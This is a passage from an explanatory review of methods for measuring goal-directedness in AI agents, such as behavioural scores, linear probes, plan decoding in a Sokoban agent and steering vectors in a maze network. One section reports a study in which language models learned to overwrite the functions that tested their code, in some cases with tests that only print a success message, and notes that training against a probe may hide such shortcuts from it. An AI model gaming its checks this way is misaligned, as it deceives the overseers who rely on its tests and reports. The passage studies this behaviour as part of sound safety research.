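Long conversations can also make language models perform worse, which could have explained the shortfall. The researchers tested this by giving three Gemini models the separate steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length can't fully explain the shortfall, although it did seem to affect Gemini 1.5 Flash. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

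The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If a model makes little effort on those too, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Training that made the model try harder only on the small tasks could therefore lower its score.

A high score isn't enough to identify an agent's goal, since "always move right" scores 1 in the original training corridor. To look for a change of goal, a tester could estimate ability from the control levels and performance from the distinguishing ones. Suppose random steps reach the cheese 10% of the time in both sets. An early checkpoint reaches it in 50% of control levels and 14% of distinguishing levels, and a later one in 90% and 18%. Success on the distinguishing levels has risen, but the score is still 0.10, since (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) and (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) both equal 0.10. Better navigation is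 enough to explain the rise, provided the two sets of levels are equally hard.

### Policies that suit many reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks as though it was optimised for some reward, without specifying which one. Their score is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

In the score for a policy π, the numerator is the chance of getting π by drawing a reward function at random and finding a policy that is optimal for it. The denominator is the chance of getting π by choosing an action at random for every state. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4^10, or about 1.05 million, possible policies, so the denominator is 1 in 1.05 million. If random reward functions led to a particular policy once in 50,000 draws, its score would be about 21.

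Xu and Rivera estimate the score with a classifier because nobody can work through every reward function. They train it on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

The main experiment used 10,000 environments of this size, with optimal policies computed for half of them and random policies chosen for the other half. Random policies stayed in the same state for ever more often than optimal ones, and this was the most useful clue for telling them apart. Optimal policies also tended to pass through states that left more options open. In environments with less structure, however, 10,000 random reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one came up at most three times. These optimal policies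 varied so much that a classifier had little to distinguish them from random ones.

Xu and Rivera also restrict the candidate utilities by sampling sparse reward functions, which favour simple goals because they assign significant reward to only a few states. In a simulated taxi environment with 500 states and 6 actions, they used a classifier to distinguish policies that came from sparse reward functions from those that came from dense ones. They were concerned that such classifiers might only detect how long an agent had trained. When they trained taxi agents for different numbers of episodes, the ratings stayed almost the same beyond about the first ten episodes, which is some evidence against that worry.

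In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings again stayed about the same. They conclude that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stayed in place. The steady ratings during training are therefore less reassuring than they seem, because this classifier could also miss a real change in the policy's goal.

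Even an exact score wouldn't separate a habit from a goal. Suppose an agent in the eleven-cell corridor can move left, move right or stay. If it is patient, its best policy is to go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. For one in eleven random reward functions, that cell is at the right-hand end, so "always move right" is optimal. Choosing an action at random for each cell would produce this rule once in 3^11, or 177,147, draws, so the habit's score is in the thousands.

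### What observed behaviour leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure only how well a chosen formal model fits the system and are not objective measures of goal-directedness. They imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, so random steps are as good as any others. They argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

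This case is only a minor problem for MEG, which is zero whenever every policy has the same expected utility. A tester can take the zero to mean that the level provides no evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could, in theory, handle some such cases by accounting for ability.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. However many levels the tester adds, an observer can always describe the goal more finely. They also point out that if two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters little for a mouse alone in a maze, but more for a language model whose users react to what it does.

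Comparisons between checkpoints are still valid despite these criticisms. A tester can check whether "seeks the cheese" predicts a checkpoint's turns in a fixed set of mazes better than "goes to the corner", and the result will be the same whatever the observer thinks counts as wanting cheese. The result depends on the hypotheses and mazes the tester chose, but if those stay the same and the ranking reverses at a later checkpoint, the policy's behaviour has changed.

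Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to tell what the agent would do after a change, even with unlimited data from the training environment. This is because the observer can't infer everything the agent believes from those data. The proof assumes that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

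In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients in the data, 40% have good blood pressure, and among them B always works while A works half the time. Every patient then starts taking another drug that makes their blood pressure good. Under one model of the disease, the AI expects B to work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so it chooses B. But another model fits the same data perfectly and predicts success for 80% with A and 40% with B. The models differ in how patients who had poor blood pressure would respond once it improved, and the original data don't show which model is right.

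Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the AI must expect B's success rate to exceed A's by at least

P(good blood pressure and B works) + P(good blood pressure and A fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

This result is negative, so the AI might still prefer A. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure and the treatments worked as often among them as before, the result would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. Predictions are therefore safer when the new conditions were already common in training.

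Distinguishing levels avoid this limit only for the change they introduce. The tester also has to work out what the agent believes, not only what it is pursuing. A mouse that walks to an empty corner may be pursuing the corner itself, or cheese that it believes is there. If further training corrected this belief, the score for "seeks the cheese" would rise just as it would if the goal had changed. One response is to compare the agent's actions with beliefs decoded from its activations.

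## Reading goals and plans from a network's activations

A mouse that wants to reach the corner may behave exactly like one that wrongly expects cheese there, but their networks' activations may differ. The activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from them, such as where the cheese is.

### Training a probe

The researchers run the policy on many levels and save one layer's activations at each step. They label each saved set with the correct answer, then fit the probe to these pairs without changing the policy. They test the probe on new levels.

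Most probes are linear. For each possible answer, a linear probe has a list of weights w, and it computes the answer's score, w · g, by multiplying each activation in the list g by its weight and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Because a linear probe can do little computation of its own, its success suggests that the network already holds the information in a simple form.

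Even if a probe's predictions are perfect, they don't show that the policy uses the information. Suppose a network in the eleven-cell corridor has one activation that equals the object's position, but its preference for moving right is 5 + 0 × that activation. A probe could recover the object's position exactly, but the network would always move right. Unused information may remain in a network because it was in the input and training never removed it. Similarly, the overtrained rats in the plus-maze still knew where the food was when they made their habitual turn.

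A probe can also succeed because its target is easy to predict from the raw input, so researchers train the same kind of probe on that input for comparison. If the second probe does equally well, the first probe's success isn't evidence that the network computed anything. This comparison matters most when the probe predicts the policy's own future. In the corridor, a policy that always moves right will visit every cell to its right, so a probe can predict its path from its position alone, even though the policy has no plan.

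The probe's size matters because a large probe, given the layout of a maze, could find the shortest path itself, whether or not the policy had found it. The probe must also be tested on levels it was not trained on, because neighbouring steps of one episode are almost identical and it could memorise a maze it saw in training.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used all these controls to investigate whether an agent had learned to plan without an explicit model of its environment. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After training for 250 million transitions (single steps of play), it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

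The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. It runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each action and carries its activations over to the next step. The researchers fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended, so a successful probe predicted the agent's later moves.

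The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for the square in question and had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. Larger ones used the 3-by-3 block centred on that square and had 1,440 weights. The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in other levels.

Judging from the scores for each answer, "never" is correct for about 80% of squares when the question is where the agent will step. The researchers therefore used macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

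F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers. A probe that always predicted "never" would be right about 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.18.

Probes that read the activations for a single square scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes, depending on the layer. The same probes on a single square of the raw board scored 0.23 and 0.25. That baseline is easy to beat, since the raw square shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. With 3-by-3 blocks, the raw-board probes improved to 0.46 and 0.52, but the activation probes improved much less, to about 0.89 and 0.94. The activations for a single square therefore already contain most of the information the probes use to predict moves and pushes, including information from elsewhere on the board.

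Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up", but this hypothesis failed the same test. They fitted probes with 10,240 weights to all of a layer's activations to predict the action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, though they were 64 times the size of the successful ones, so probe size alone evidently does not guarantee a high score.

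### How the plans change before the agent acts

The decoded directions usually form paths from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch these paths change from tick to tick. In one level, the decoded plan first pushed a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, the plan switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the plan changed to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they show that the agent can change its plan but not how often it does.

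In a more systematic test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. On average, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as the ticks went by.

The researchers also built levels with a trap, where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals off a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without a pause when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed a pause of three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. An agent that searches back from the far end of the corridor should show this pattern. A simpler rule might show it too, because information in this kind of network spreads largely from each square to its neighbours, and so takes longer to arrive from the far end of a longer corridor.

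### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

If the agent acts on these plans, changing them should change what it does. Researchers can edit the plans using the weights a probe has learned for an answer. For example, adding the weights for "never" to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that the agent will never step on that square.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent took the short route. They edited the network's activations by adding a vector for "never" along the short route at every step, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent took it. The routes were paths for the agent itself in 200 levels and paths for a box in another 200, with each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole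 puzzle by the long route, which ruled out edits that merely confused it. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

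The probe's weights did better than random vectors in every case. The results for random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five sets, so some random edits must have diverted the agent quite often. The evidence is strongest for box paths at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

In another 200 trap levels, the agent failed every time unless it had a pause. Editing its plan let it solve many of them without one. Because the edits improved the agent's performance, their effect is harder to explain as damage. However, edits to the planned box pushes at layer 2 worked no better than random vectors, even though the probes predicted box pushes best at that layer. The layer with the best probe score is therefore not always the best place to change behaviour.

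### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues made all their edits to the finished agent. To find out when the plans appeared, they saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million. At each one they collected new episodes and fitted new 160-weight probes, because the correct answers depend on what that checkpoint goes on to do.

The researchers then measured how much each checkpoint benefited from extra computation. Each checkpoint played 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, which were harder than those in training, once normally and once with a five-step pause at the start. The researchers counted the levels it failed normally but solved after the pause. A checkpoint that solved 400 levels normally and another 50 after the pause would score 5%. This count includes levels where the pause helped by luck, so a tester should also count the levels the checkpoint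 solved normally but failed after the pause.

Checkpoints with better-developed plans gained more from the pause. The researchers describe the correlation as strong, and it held for all three layers. The probes improved mostly early in training, but after 50 million transitions they still scored somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent.

The researchers also compared the decoded plan at the first tick of the pause with the plan at the fifteenth. The checkpoints whose plans improved during the pause also solved more levels because of the pause. This link is closer than the first because it relates the extra computation's effect on the plan to its effect on the number of levels solved.

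The timing tested the planning hypothesis. If pausing had begun to help long before any plan could be decoded, the agent would have to have been using the time for something else. But many abilities improve together early in training, so almost any of them would correlate positively with the benefit from pausing. The 50 checkpoints are also far from independent, since they come from one run and each inherits its parameters from the one before.

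Probe scores can also rise because the policy becomes more predictable. No probe can predict the moves of a policy that acts at random. If that policy then learned to go right every time, a probe would predict its moves perfectly, even though no plan had formed. Fitting a probe on the raw board at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise came from greater predictability.

Repeating the edits at each checkpoint would be more informative still. If edits to the plan began to redirect the agent just as the pause began to help, at a point in training that varied between runs, general improvement would be a poor explanation of the shared timing.

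These results concern how the agent reaches an outcome, not which outcome it wants. The targets earned the reward in every level, so an agent planning toward a proxy goal could have produced similar results. Decoding plans in distinguishing levels would help, because the tester could see where the agent planned to go before it moved, and whether it had considered the other destination.

### Decoding what a language model believes

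Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out whether GPT-OSS-20B made wrong moves because it had a wrong picture of the grid. This was the finished language model they had also tested on rotated grids and useless keys. They gave the probe the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and the coordinates of one cell. The probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

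A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The researchers take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

However, the linear probe could not have reproduced walls scattered among open cells, even if the model stored every wall in a simple form. For each possible answer, the probe scores a cell by adding a fixed multiple of each coordinate to a number computed from the activations. The boundary between any two answers is therefore a straight line across the grid, and the cells with one answer lie in a single region that contains no others. Fitting a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. When the probes instead predicted the distance to the goal, the average error before reasoning was 3.40 steps for the linear probe and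 3.16 for the nonlinear one, a much smaller gap.

The control on raw input also works differently here, because the whole grid is in the prompt and a program could score 100% by looking up the cell. The map probe therefore measures how much of the grid can be recovered from a few activations, not what the model has worked out. A probe that receives only the coordinates would be a more useful comparison, since it could guess many of the walls round the edge without the model's activations.

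The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled nearby cells as goals. Its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on 15 by 15 grids. The probe captured the walls less well.

### A wrong belief or a missing goal?

At each step, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded grid. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

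The share that the decoded map explained ranged from 88.4% in sparse grids to 37.4% in the densest mazes. The model made most of its mistakes in those mazes, where about a third of its moves were wrong.

Some matches will occur by chance. If one move out of four is best on the true grid and the decoded map has a different best move, a wrong move chosen at random will match the decoded map one time in three. To measure how far 57.9% exceeds chance, a tester could repeat the calculation with equally blurred maps decoded from the activations for a different grid.

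The researchers also report the reverse calculation, which is a bigger problem for their conclusion. On 15-by-15 grids, their percentages imply that about 13% of moves were right only on the decoded grid and about 13% only on the true grid. On 7-by-7 grids, about 1% were right only on the decoded grid and about 9% only on the true one. If the decoded grid captured the model's internal representation, the model's moves should fit that grid wherever the two grids disagree. On the small grids, they usually fit the true grid instead. The model evidently had information that the probe missed, perhaps because it could look back at the grid in its prompt while it reasoned.

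To allow for blur in the decoded maps, the researchers also counted a move as right if it was best for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. By this measure, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, so it would also raise the score of a model that moved at random.

The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, while a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Random guessing would give 25%. Before reasoning, this probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here because moves often repeat, so a probe can do well by predicting a straight line.

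The researchers tried three sizes of this probe to check whether it was solving the grids itself. The largest did no better overall than the middle one, which they take as evidence that it wasn't. With only 3,000 training runs, though, the largest may have overfitted.

To test whether the model relied on its internal representation of the grid, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and kept pairs where the two grids shared no correct move and the model chose correctly on both. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers changed it, but only when done at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where both grids had the same correct move, copying left the move unchanged,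 so the procedure itself did not visibly disrupt the model.

Copying the activations from every layer at the grid text is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, so its success is unsurprising and isn't evidence about the decoded map in particular. The failures at single layers don't show that the model didn't use the map, because the other layers still held the original grid and the model had usually written down a move by the end of its reasoning.

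The mouse's trip to the empty corner fits a false belief if a probe places the cheese there, and a proxy goal or a habit if the probe places it elsewhere. But researchers normally train a probe on where the cheese really is, so when its prediction is wrong, they can't tell whether the error is the mouse's or the probe's. They can reduce this problem by fitting the probe on levels where the mouse behaves correctly and using it on levels where it doesn't. The cheese's position must vary widely across the levels used for fitting, since a probe trained only on levels with cheese in the corner will predict the corner every time.

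The probe also has to cover the relevant belief. The maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B's activations had no category for keys, and even a perfect map would not show whether the model believed a useless key would help it.

### Repeating a probe along a training run

A researcher who follows a policy through training can fit a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether the information is present, or reuse an old probe to test whether the network still stores it in the same format.

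The old and new probes can disagree completely. Suppose that at one checkpoint the first activation is high when the cheese is on the left, and by a later checkpoint the second activation has taken over this role. The old probe's accuracy falls to chance, while a new probe still works perfectly. A researcher with only the old probe would wrongly report that the network had stopped tracking the cheese, and one with only new probes would miss that a different activation now encodes its position.

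Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, made both kinds of measurement on language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their answers. The models first rewrote the tests with checks that their own code failed, then mostly tried to solve the problems, and after about 25 steps went back to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that only printed a success message. This sequence appeared in all five runs of each model.

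Wu and Tang took the average difference between the activations for paired sentences, rather than fitting a classifier. In each pair, one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. None of the sentences was about programming. The average difference is a direction, and a new text is scored by how far its activations point that way. They made directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in a similar way.

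They computed the directions separately for the original model, a model trained without access to the tests, and a model that had learned to cheat. The original model's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those of each trained model, where 1 means identical. They then used the original model's directions throughout training. The shortcut score rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in the run without access to the tests, while the other two directions tracked cheating less well.

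The shortcut direction therefore existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning changed how strongly the model's activations pointed in that direction while the model worked.

A format that survives training is less impressive if training barely changed the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. The activations before and after had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 on a set of test prompts, so a probe trained on the earlier model still worked on the later one. The paper leaves these models out of its main analysis for that reason. Anyone who reports that a fixed probe still works should also report how much the activations changed.

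Stability in an ordinary run may not carry over to one where the model learns to cheat. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the changes to a model's parameters at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was around 0.8 in a normal run and about 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. This is a reason to refit probes when behaviour changes, although the result concerns parameters rather than activations, and the directions that Wu and Tang measured did persist in models that cheated.

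A shortcut score can rise during training because the model's parameters have changed or because the model is writing different text. Any competent reader would recognise a test function that only prints "passed" as a shortcut, so the score might reflect the code itself rather than what led the model to write it. To separate these, a researcher could feed the same cheating code to every checkpoint, including the original model. If the original model scores as high as the later checkpoints, the rise during training came from the text. A high score before the model has written any code would be better evidence of a disposition to cheat.

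Researchers can also use a probe to shape training, but this makes it less useful as a measurement. Wu and Tang reduced the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores, and the share of test problems on which one model cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. After such training, a low score could mean that the model is less inclined to take shortcuts, or that it takes them in a way the probe no longer detects. Researchers would need a behavioural test or a probe that was not used in the training to tell which.

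## Steering behaviour by editing a goal representation

Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plans to test whether it used them. Researchers can test a goal in the same way with activation steering, which changes a network's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. If a mouse navigates using an internal record of where the cheese is, changing that record should make it go competently to another place. If the edit merely damages the network, the mouse should dither or get stuck.

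Mini and colleagues steered the maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They ran all their experiments on the fully trained network.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through its computation, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in all. Each position in a channel corresponds roughly to a position in the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

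To test whether these channels influence behaviour, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the eleven channels' activations into a run on the first. They then checked whether the most likely action at the decision square had changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The 11% would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they evidently carry something else too. The 40% understates the channels' influence, because cheese in a new place often lies in the same direction from the decision square, so the action need not change.

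Another measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Copying the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. A random cheese location increased the change only for the chosen channels, as predicted, but the effect was small. Averaging over all squares may obscure large changes at a few forks, since a mouse in a corridor has few sensible choices wherever the cheese is.

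### Moving the target with one number

Channel 55, one of the eleven, is normally positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in it to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. They had chosen the value 5.5 by hand, using one maze.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. For a target whose shortest path has t steps, they calculated

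score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t),

where each p is the probability that the network takes the correct next step. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

These scores can help compare one edit with another, but they are not success rates. Taking the t-th root makes long and short paths comparable, but it also hides a low probability at a single fork. If a mouse takes nine steps correctly with probability 0.99 each and chooses correctly at one fork with probability 0.1, it follows the whole path only about 9% of the time, yet the path scores 0.79.

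The mouse starts at the bottom left and tends most strongly to follow the path to the top right. Edits worked best for targets on or near that path. When Mini and colleagues edited the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the path and below 0.3 for those 25 steps away from it. The unedited network also seldom goes that far off the path, so they divided each score by the unedited network's score for the same square. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit still helped with distant targets, though less than with near ones. The target's direction also mattered. In a discussion of the original post, one of the researchers guessed that the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom right, but nobody had measured these rates.

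Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The researchers infer that the cheese also influences the network through mechanisms they have not found. Alternatively, one high number may only crudely imitate the effect of real cheese on the same eleven channels. Copying those entire channels from a run with the cheese on the target square would help distinguish the two explanations.

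The edit is equally strong everywhere, but it loses much of its effect far from the usual path. This narrows an earlier objection, that the network has one goal, the cheese, but becomes less able to pursue it away from the training region. A weak representation of distant cheese at this layer can't fully explain that decline. Some of it must arise later, where the network turns locations into moves. The objection could still be right if those later stages are undertrained.

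### Hiding the cheese

A "cheese vector" is the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese, both measured with the mouse at its starting square. For example, if a toy network's two activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). Mini and colleagues subtracted the real vector, which has 32,768 numbers, from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this reproduces the activations without cheese. At other squares the activations are different, so the subtraction could easily have produced nonsense.

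Editing the network with the cheese vector greatly reduced the mouse's probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The edited mouse usually carried on towards the top right. When the researchers instead added random numbers of similar size, the mouse's behaviour became somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

Cheese vectors from other mazes provide a stricter control, since the researchers made them in the same way. They usually had no effect unless the cheese in the other maze had been within about two squares of the same position. The vector therefore seems to hide cheese at one location rather than remove the mouse's interest in cheese generally. In terms of the rat experiments, this is like putting the food out of sight rather than making it unwanted. In some mazes, the edited mouse behaved just as it did when the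 researchers took the cheese away, though in a few it behaved differently. Adding the vector did not draw the mouse more strongly to the cheese, which also makes sense if the network was already detecting it.

One reader asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, and that any motivation will turn out to be made of mechanical parts like this one. The disagreement hardly matters for telling a goal from a habit, because a mouse that goes wherever its network places the cheese is tracking the cheese under either description. It matters more for the claim that the edit changed the mouse's goal, because the edit may have misled the mouse about the cheese's position without changing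 what it wants.

### A vector for the top-right corner

Turner, who worked on the maze project, looked for a second vector after a colleague noticed that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze's open squares extended closer to that corner of the picture. Turner copied an ordinary maze, opened a corridor to the corner in the copy, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the corner. In some mazes where it normally stopped in a nearby dead end, it now reached the corner.

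The effect depended on the strength of the edit. In one maze, the vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength, but at twenty times full strength it sent the mouse down or left. A test of only the largest edit would have shown no sign of an attraction to the corner.

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This suggests that the network has two tendencies that researchers can influence separately, but it is a weak test of their independence because both edits push the mouse away from the cheese and towards the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector alone gives better evidence. The mouse still headed competently for the top right, so something other than the cheese must have been guiding it.

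Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner did not know why. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. In that case, subtracting the vector should have lowered the priority. If the vector instead makes the network respond as though a corridor were open, subtracting it would do little in a maze without one. This would match the result for the cheese vector, which had no effect when the researchers added it to mazes where the cheese was already visible.

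One attempt to transfer the vector also fits this second explanation. Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, and the mouse went to the middle. A small maze fills only part of the picture, so its top-right corner is closer to the middle of the picture than a large maze's. The vector may therefore represent a location in the picture rather than the idea of a corner. Even so, the mouse must have some attraction to the top right, because a corridor leading there changed its route.

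Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on essentially all of those that ever took a detour to reach cheese, although the results were ambiguous for one and less clean for another. The network trained with cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese elsewhere, so the vector had no cheese-seeking behaviour to change. All of these networks had also finished training.

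### An agent with several targets

Later researchers looked for similar channels in a network trained on the game Heist. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The researchers found no channels reserved for particular targets. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different average levels. Vectors meant to steer the agent towards or away from one object were much less effective than similar vectors had been in the maze.

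A cruder edit, shifting every activation in one layer by the same amount, did change the agent's behaviour. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the unedited agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key 93% of the time. After the researchers added 4.8 to each activation, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects each object, so adding 4.8 may have made the network respond as though it already had the blue key. If so, the edit changed the network's record of progress through the game, and could have left its goals unchanged. The researchers could not fully explain why lowering the activations led to the red key.

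Setting the activations to zero in selected regions of the grid also made the agent avoid those arms of the maze, whichever objects were there. This network therefore seems to mark places still worth visiting, whereas the maze network marked the position of one object. A method that finds goal channels in one network may fail in another that has goals but stores them differently.

The researchers saved 60 checkpoints but took most of their results from one. They confirmed that the marking of regions persisted at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed, so a list of important channels from one checkpoint may be out of date at the next.

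### Why an edit can fail

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to steer an agent in Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The researcher trained probes to predict which goal the agent was pursuing, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation. The steering vectors did not redirect the agent.

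The researcher succeeded with a different intervention, retraining copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transplanting some of the altered parameters into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy. The researcher concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no general goal-directed reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal.

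The failed steering only weakly supports that conclusion, because the vectors may be at fault. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) demonstrate this with a small grid with two routes to the goal. They subtracted the average activations on the lower route from those on the upper one and added the result to the network. The probability of taking the upper route was 0.43 without an edit, 0.41 with this vector and 0.45 with a random one.

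At the fork, the network receives the same picture whichever way the agent is about to go, so the difference in activations there is zero. The averages differ only because of squares the agent visits after choosing. The vector therefore reflects the results of the choice and may not influence the choice. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is computed from two different pictures of the maze with the mouse on the same square.

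Poupart and colleagues then calculated which change in the activations would make the preferred actions more likely. Adding that change raised the probability of taking the upper route to 0.82, so the network could be steered after all. But this reveals little about goals, because an edit optimised to produce an action might work equally well on a policy with a fixed habit, for instance by making "up" more likely at the fork. Transplanting retrained parameters has the same weakness. To learn what a network represents, researchers should build the edit from the supposed goal, such as the cheese's position, rather than from the action they hope to cause.

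An edit can also fail because it is in the wrong layer or covers too little of the network, as with the single-layer edits to GPT-OSS-20B. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that language models represented some concepts that researchers could steer only in late layers, where the concepts were aligned with the model's output. In the maze network, editing all eleven channels worked better than editing one, even when the single-channel edit used a larger value.

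### What a successful edit shows

Redirecting the mouse rules out a fixed habit such as "go up and right", since such a habit would not depend on the edited number. When the mouse has to walk away from the target first to get round a wall, redirecting it also rules out a rule of always stepping towards the target. At least in the mazes where the edit works, the network can find a route to a location it represents internally.

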